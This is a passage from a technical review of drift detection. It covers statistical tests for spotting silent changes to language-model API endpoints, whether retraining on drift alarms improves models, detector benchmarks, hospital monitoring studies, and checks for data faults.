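| KS test on word count | 11,000 | $11–37 | 3% of texts come from another model |
| Kernel test on answers | 250 | $0.16 | 42 steps of fine-tuning |
| Log-probabilities | 10 | $0.00016 | 1 step of fine-tuning |
| Nearly tied prompts | 15 | $0.00025 | 1 step of fine-tuning |

The last column combines results from different models and different standards of detection. The nearly tied prompts had an AUC of 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning. If the statistic were normally distributed with equal spread in both cases, that would mean a power of only about 48% at α = 0.05. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less.

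### Variation between identical requests

The same request can give different log-probabilities even if the provider has changed nothing, because the result depends slightly on which machine handles it and which other requests the server processes at the same time. If the ten requests from each date go out in a single burst, they may all reach the same machine, and a difference between two machines can then produce a significant result in the permutation test even if the model is the same. Chauvin and colleagues compared two adjacent 24-hour windows of hourly requests in their live monitoring. They reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An hourly test at α = 0.05 would give about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint.

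Normal variation is larger when the reference comes from another source, because honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider was secretly answering 10% of requests with a cheaper model. With the threshold adjusted to allow for honest differences, the kernel test had no power at 200 requests.

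Their own method requires the published weights of the model the provider claims to serve. It measures how improbable each answer is under that model, adjusts for the overall temperature, and counts the answers that remain very improbable. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, and a few minutes of computing, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that served the claimed model. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it almost never detected the change.

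A reference sample can also go out of date. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) describes checks of three models on four dates, about two weeks apart. The difference between the models' low-effort and high-effort settings varied from date to date, although the test set-up stayed the same. A customer who compares a reseller with an old sample from the original provider may therefore blame the reseller for a change the provider made. Collecting both samples on the same day avoids this.

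### Changes that the chosen prompts miss

A test covers only the prompts it uses. In the study by Gao and colleagues, eleven endpoints failed, eight of them on the Wikipedia prompts and the other three only on coding or general instruction prompts. A test that checks only one token misses changes that appear later in the answer, such as the effect of a setting that shortens answers. A provider could also recognize the test prompt and send it to the old model.

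A fault may also affect only some requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and early September 2025, and the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model. At that rate, 15 test requests would have produced two or three faulty answers on average, and none about 7% of the time.

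The tester also needs to query the product that customers use. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints to three changes in products built on its models, including its coding assistant, Claude Code. The API was unaffected, so testing it would have missed those changes.

### Has the model become better or worse?

All four methods measure how far apart the answers are, not how good they are. A single step of fine-tuning is detectable but may make no difference to users, and an improvement triggers the same alarm as a decline. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on coding problems, and found that the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in that difference (R² = 0.392). Some pairs had a large MMD and nearly equal accuracy, often because both endpoints were almost always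 wrong, but in different ways.

An alarm also does not show what the provider changed. If the provider has replaced the model, comparing the new answers with those of known models can help identify the replacement. For example, language models asked for a random number favor certain numbers, and Bruckner (2026) uses such one-token answers in *One Token Is Enough* to identify which model is responding.

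The customer can check whether accuracy has fallen by asking questions whose correct answers it already knows. Unlike the bank, it need not wait for labels, and it can reuse the same questions after every alarm. The 100 algebra questions detected changes nearly as well as the log-probabilities and also showed whether accuracy rose or fell, but each test costs about 37 cents and covers only algebra. Dima and colleagues point out that public test questions may be in a model's training data, so a customer learns more from private questions that resemble its own use.

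## Do drift alarms improve models in practice?

The usual response to a drift alarm is to retrain the model on recent data. In experiments this usually works better than leaving the model alone, but retraining on a fixed schedule often does as well or better, and the choice of model tends to matter more than either kind of retraining. Retraining needs recent labels. Most of the experiments below give the model each label right after its prediction, even when the detector uses only inputs. A bank that waits a year for its labels would gain less from any of these methods.

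### Alarms against schedules

Gower-Winter and colleagues, who described the window dilemma, also compared 22 methods on 11 real data streams of 1,600 to 581,012 cases. Their simple learners were a naive Bayes classifier and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. Some versions restarted the learner from scratch when a detector raised an alarm. Others restarted it at fixed intervals, usually every 60 cases, regardless of drift. Two of the four detectors, DDM and ADWIN, track the classifier's errors. D3 and IBDD use only the inputs, and D3 works as a domain classifier.

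The team also tested ordinary random forests, retrained at regular intervals on either the latest batch or all the data so far, with batches of 50 to 5,000 cases. The table gives the accuracy of six methods on four of the streams, and each method's median rank among all 22 methods across all the streams.

| Method | Electricity prices | Insects, sudden changes | Typing patterns | Rialto Bridge images | Median rank |
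|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree, no restarts | 80.2% | 54.9% | 70.0% | 27.3% | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree, restart every 60 cases | 86.0% | 40.0% | 69.7% | 53.9% | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree, restart after D3 alarms | 86.4% | 59.4% | 74.9% | 55.8% | 9 |
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3% | 71.4% | 87.4% | 72.8% | 2 |
| Random forest, retrained on latest batch | 81.9% | 69.8% | 81.7% | 80.3% | 4 |
| Random forest, retrained on all data so far | 78.2% | 63.2% | 82.3% | 81.3% | 3 |

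Restarting the Hoeffding tree on D3's alarms gave higher accuracy than no restarts on 9 of the 11 streams and higher accuracy than fixed restarts on 8, so alarms without labels had some value. Fixed restarts did badly on the insect data, probably because 60 cases are too few to learn six classes from 33 features.

Switching to a forest improved accuracy much more than adding a detector. The adaptive random forest, which gives each tree its own drift detector and replaces trees that go out of date, had the best median rank. But it learned from every case immediately, while the ordinary forests waited for their next retraining. When the team made it and a second online forest, which uses no detector, wait too, the most accurate of the four was always one of the two ordinary forests. The one retrained on all the data so far came first on eight of the 11 streams, which suggests that discarding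 old data, the usual response to an alarm, is often a mistake.

Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it reacts to drift. They did not test retraining an ordinary forest whenever a detector raised an alarm, so their experiment can't establish whether the same forest does better when retrained on a schedule or in response to alarms.

### Why frequent alarms look good

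Drift alarms can improve a model's accuracy even when they are random. Žliobaitė (2013) showed this in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, using the electricity stream from the table. Every half hour for two years, the stream records whether the price in New South Wales rose or fell, and 58% of the labels are falls. The detector raised alarms at random. After each alarm, a simple classifier discarded the earlier data and predicted whichever label had been more common since. Without alarms, it always predicted a fall and was right 58% of the time. With an alarm after every record, it repeated the last label and was right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, accuracy rose with the number of alarms.

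An alarm after every record makes the model repeat the last label, which is right 85% of the time on this stream because prices keep rising or falling for hours at a time. If the labels were independent, the accuracy would be only 0.58² + 0.42² = 51%. Žliobaitė also ran 12 standard methods on the stream, and only two beat 85%. The Hoeffding tree with D3's alarms reached 86.4%, barely better than repeating the last label.

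Lukats and colleagues found a similar pattern with label-free detectors. On most of their 11 streams, accuracy rose with the number of alarms up to a point, then fell because the classifier had too little data to learn from between restarts. IBDD, which can raise a new alarm right after the last one, gave the highest accuracy on five streams. One of them was the insect stream with sudden changes, the only stream where they could check alarms against a record of the changes. Even with its best settings for detection, IBDD missed 40% of those changes and raised a false alarm about every 2,450 cases. Accuracy also differed little between detectors on that stream, with the best results of all seven between 65.4% and 66.6%.

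How much a false alarm harms accuracy depends on what the model would have done without it. In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) also used a detector that raises alarms at random, on synthetic streams of 500 batches with 200 cases each. Accuracy was higher when the detector missed fewer changes, but it also tended to rise with the false-alarm rate. False alarms do almost no harm in this set-up because the classifier learns from a single batch and then stays fixed until the next alarm, so a false alarm replaces one model trained on 200 cases with another. The random detector also raised more alarms on streams with more changes, which makes the correlations with accuracy harder to interpret.

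### When a correct alarm does harm

If the model would otherwise keep learning, restarting it throws away useful data. Suppose a bank estimates the default rate of one group of borrowers from 500 loans, and the true rate then changes from 10%. After 100 new loans, the bank can estimate the new rate from all 600 loans or from only the new ones.

| New default rate | Typical error, all 600 loans | Typical error, 100 new loans only |
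|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 20% | 8.4 points | 4.0 points |

After a small change, the old loans are slightly misleading, but 100 new loans are too few to replace them. Restarting with only the new loans is then the wrong response, even though the alarm was correct.

In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) studied this question on synthetic data, using four standard generators to produce 500 streams each. Every stream had 1,000 cases and one sudden change in P(Y|X) near the middle. Three kinds of classifier learned continuously and restarted after each alarm. The detectors were FHDDM, ADWIN and KSWIN, the sliding-window KS test. FHDDM monitors the classifier's errors, and presumably the other two did so here as well. For comparison, Vaquet and Hinder also ran a perfect detector and a classifier that learned continuously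 without alarms.

On the Sine generator, where the change flips the labels, correct alarms clearly reduced error. On the SEA generator, where the change is mild, streams with a correct alarm had higher error than streams without one, and even the perfect detector did no better than continuous learning alone. More false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of the 36 combinations of generator, classifier and detector, and with lower error in only two. Later detection was associated with higher error in 23 combinations. Repeated alarms about the same real change were associated with higher error in 12 of the 29 combinations where this could be tested.

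These correlations do not prove that the alarms caused the errors, because a detector that follows errors also raises more alarms when the classifier does badly for some other reason. The streams are also short, so a restarted model has only about 500 cases to recover. However, Vaquet and Hinder chose sudden changes in P(Y|X) because these had raised errors the most in earlier work, so alarms probably help even less with slower or weaker drift. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blind Spot Paradox* that continuous learning can also hide a change from an outside monitor of the errors, because the model recovers before the monitor has enough evidence.

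### Testing the detector itself

Real data streams rarely come with a record of when they changed, so researchers who want to measure drift detection directly have to insert changes at known points.

Cerqueira and colleagues do this with seven shuffled real datasets, running 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. An alarm counts as correct if it comes within a set number of cases after the change. The main score is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes that the detector finds. They also measure the delay, as a fraction of the longest delay allowed, and the number of false alarms per fixed number of cases. They choose each detector's settings using the other six datasets, so that it isn't tuned on the data used to test it.

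The version of ABCD that ranked among the best detectors tracks the classifier's errors, while a second version, ABCD(X), uses only the features. For sudden changes, ABCD(X) ranked first of 14 detectors on every dataset when the features were rearranged. Its average rank was 13.1 when labels were swapped, as the power bound implies, and, more surprisingly, 12.7 when every case with one chosen feature above its median was removed. The true KS gap for that feature is 0.5, which equals the critical value at about 15 cases per window. None of the 14 detectors ran a KS test on each feature, so the benchmark does not show how well this simple method would have done.

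Shuffling also makes the test easier than real use. In the earlier example, detectors calibrated on shuffled data raised far more false alarms when the same data was kept in its original order.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) show in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* that the ranking of detectors can depend on the classifier whose errors they monitor. They scored three detectors by the mean time ratio, the average time between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, times the share of changes detected. On one stream, DDM was the best detector with a naive Bayes classifier, scoring 29.6, and the worst with a Hoeffding tree, scoring 1.1.

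Their framework therefore uses one simple classifier, which divides the inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent label in each cell. It also separates false alarms from repeated alarms about a change that the detector has already found. The overall score is

share of changes detected × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − delay as a fraction of the longest allowed)

A detector that finds four of five changes (0.8), raises one false alarm, so that four of its five alarms are correct (0.8), and takes a quarter of the allowed time (0.75) scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48. Iovine and colleagues ran ten detectors with default settings on 16 datasets, using nine versions of the grid classifier. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but raised many false alarms, while DDM and the Page–Hinkley test raised few but reacted slowly.

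The two frameworks define the false-alarm rate differently. Suppose a detector finds five changes in 50,000 cases and raises five false alarms. Iovine and colleagues would report a false-alarm rate of 50%, and Cerqueira and colleagues would report one per 10,000 cases. Iovine and colleagues also count only a rise in the classifier's error as a reason for an alarm, so their benchmark does not cover tests on unlabelled inputs.

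### Alarms and accuracy in hospitals

With hospital records, researchers can compare drift alarms with a model's measured accuracy after real changes. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. Their model checked for 14 conditions, and their label-free monitor applied an MMD test to image features and model outputs together.

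The monitor raised an alarm, with some delay, during the first wave of the pandemic, but the model's average AUC for telling images with a condition from images without it hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to drift. A hospital could also take the result as evidence that drift alarms are a poor way to monitor accuracy. However, an average over a fixed list of conditions can't show whether the model overlooks a new disease, so the alarm may still have been useful.

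The monitor also needed a lot of data. When the team artificially raised the proportion of male patients, it detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images per sample, but with 500 it detected no increase of any size. A small provider can take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also varied by age, with a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggering an alarm, while patients over 65 required a 30% increase.

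In a second study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), alarms did coincide with a loss of accuracy. The researchers used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals, and their model predicted each day whether a patient would die within two weeks. They compared several label-free tests, including KS, on artificial data shifts and chose an MMD test on the model's outputs.

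At one hospital, the drift test detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. Both changes lowered the model's performance for some groups, and its AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. The drift test detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. It also detected no shift between earlier data and the pandemic as a whole, but it did detect one in April 2020 when applied to 14-day windows.

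Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model after alarms significantly improved its performance during the pandemic. They simulated deployment on past records, and apparently used the same simulation to tune the alarm threshold, the window and the amount of retraining data. A hospital facing a new event could not tune these settings on that event in advance, so it might gain less.

These studies cover only a few events, as does the test of D3M on hospital records, where alarms were rare while performance was stable. That is too few to establish what a hospital would need to know, which is the share of its alarms over several years that will coincide with a real loss of performance. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests a cautious use of alarms. Institutions could record what normal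 images look like when they install a model, then measure its performance again when the images change noticeably. Kore and colleagues recommend alarms mainly for hospitals that can't get labels in time. Where labels arrive in time, a drift test can help explain a fall in accuracy, but it does not make the model safer.

### Monitoring for faults

Some users want to know about any change in their data, whether or not it harms a model. Lukats and colleagues give the example of coastal observatories, which stream sensor readings to scientists with no classification task. A good monitor there reveals real changes quickly and makes their causes easy to find. Teams that run models also want to know about changes in the software and instruments that supply their data. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), an interview study, lists new laboratory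 hardware among the changes that can make predictions fail, and its participants commonly reported such problems.

Simple input tests work best on data faults, because many faults cause a large change in a single feature. Suppose a laboratory starts to report blood sugar in mmol/L instead of mg/dL, which divides every value by 18. A normal reading of 90 becomes 5, and nearly every new value lies below every old one. With 1,000 old values, a KS test needs only two new ones to detect the change. If nothing had changed, the chance that both would be lower than all the old values, or both higher, is 2/C(1002,2), or about four in a million. That is far below the Bonferroni threshold for 50 features. Engineers also learn from the alarm which column to check, long before any labels arrive.

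Other faults need even simpler checks. Suppose the share of loan applications with no recorded income rises from 1% to 5%, with 1,000 applications in each window. If the software drops missing values before the KS test, and they are missing at random, the test can't detect the change. If it replaces them with zeros, the true gap between the two distributions is at most 0.04, below the critical value of 0.061. Counting the missing values works much better, because a difference of about 1.5 percentage points is already significant. A rule about repeated readings also catches a sensor stuck on one value more easily than a two-sample test does. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a library of 60 data-quality measures for medical AI, treats completeness, consistent formatting and distribution drift as separate properties. The KS test is most useful for faults that leave every value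 plausible, such as a sensor that starts to read 10% too high.

If the only concern is accuracy, the case for input tests is much weaker. A bank that gets its labels quickly can track its error rate and retrain on a schedule. If its labels come late, retraining in response to an alarm won't help, because the recent cases have no labels yet. The alarm can prompt the bank to buy labels for some of those cases, but buying labels for a random sample on a schedule also catches pure concept shift, which input tests miss. Someone also has to investigate each alarm, even if the change is too small to matter.

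A bank that retrains on a schedule should still check its data for faults before each retraining. If a fault turns half of the incomes into zeros, the retrained model will treat zero as an ordinary income, and its predictions may get worse again when engineers repair the fault.
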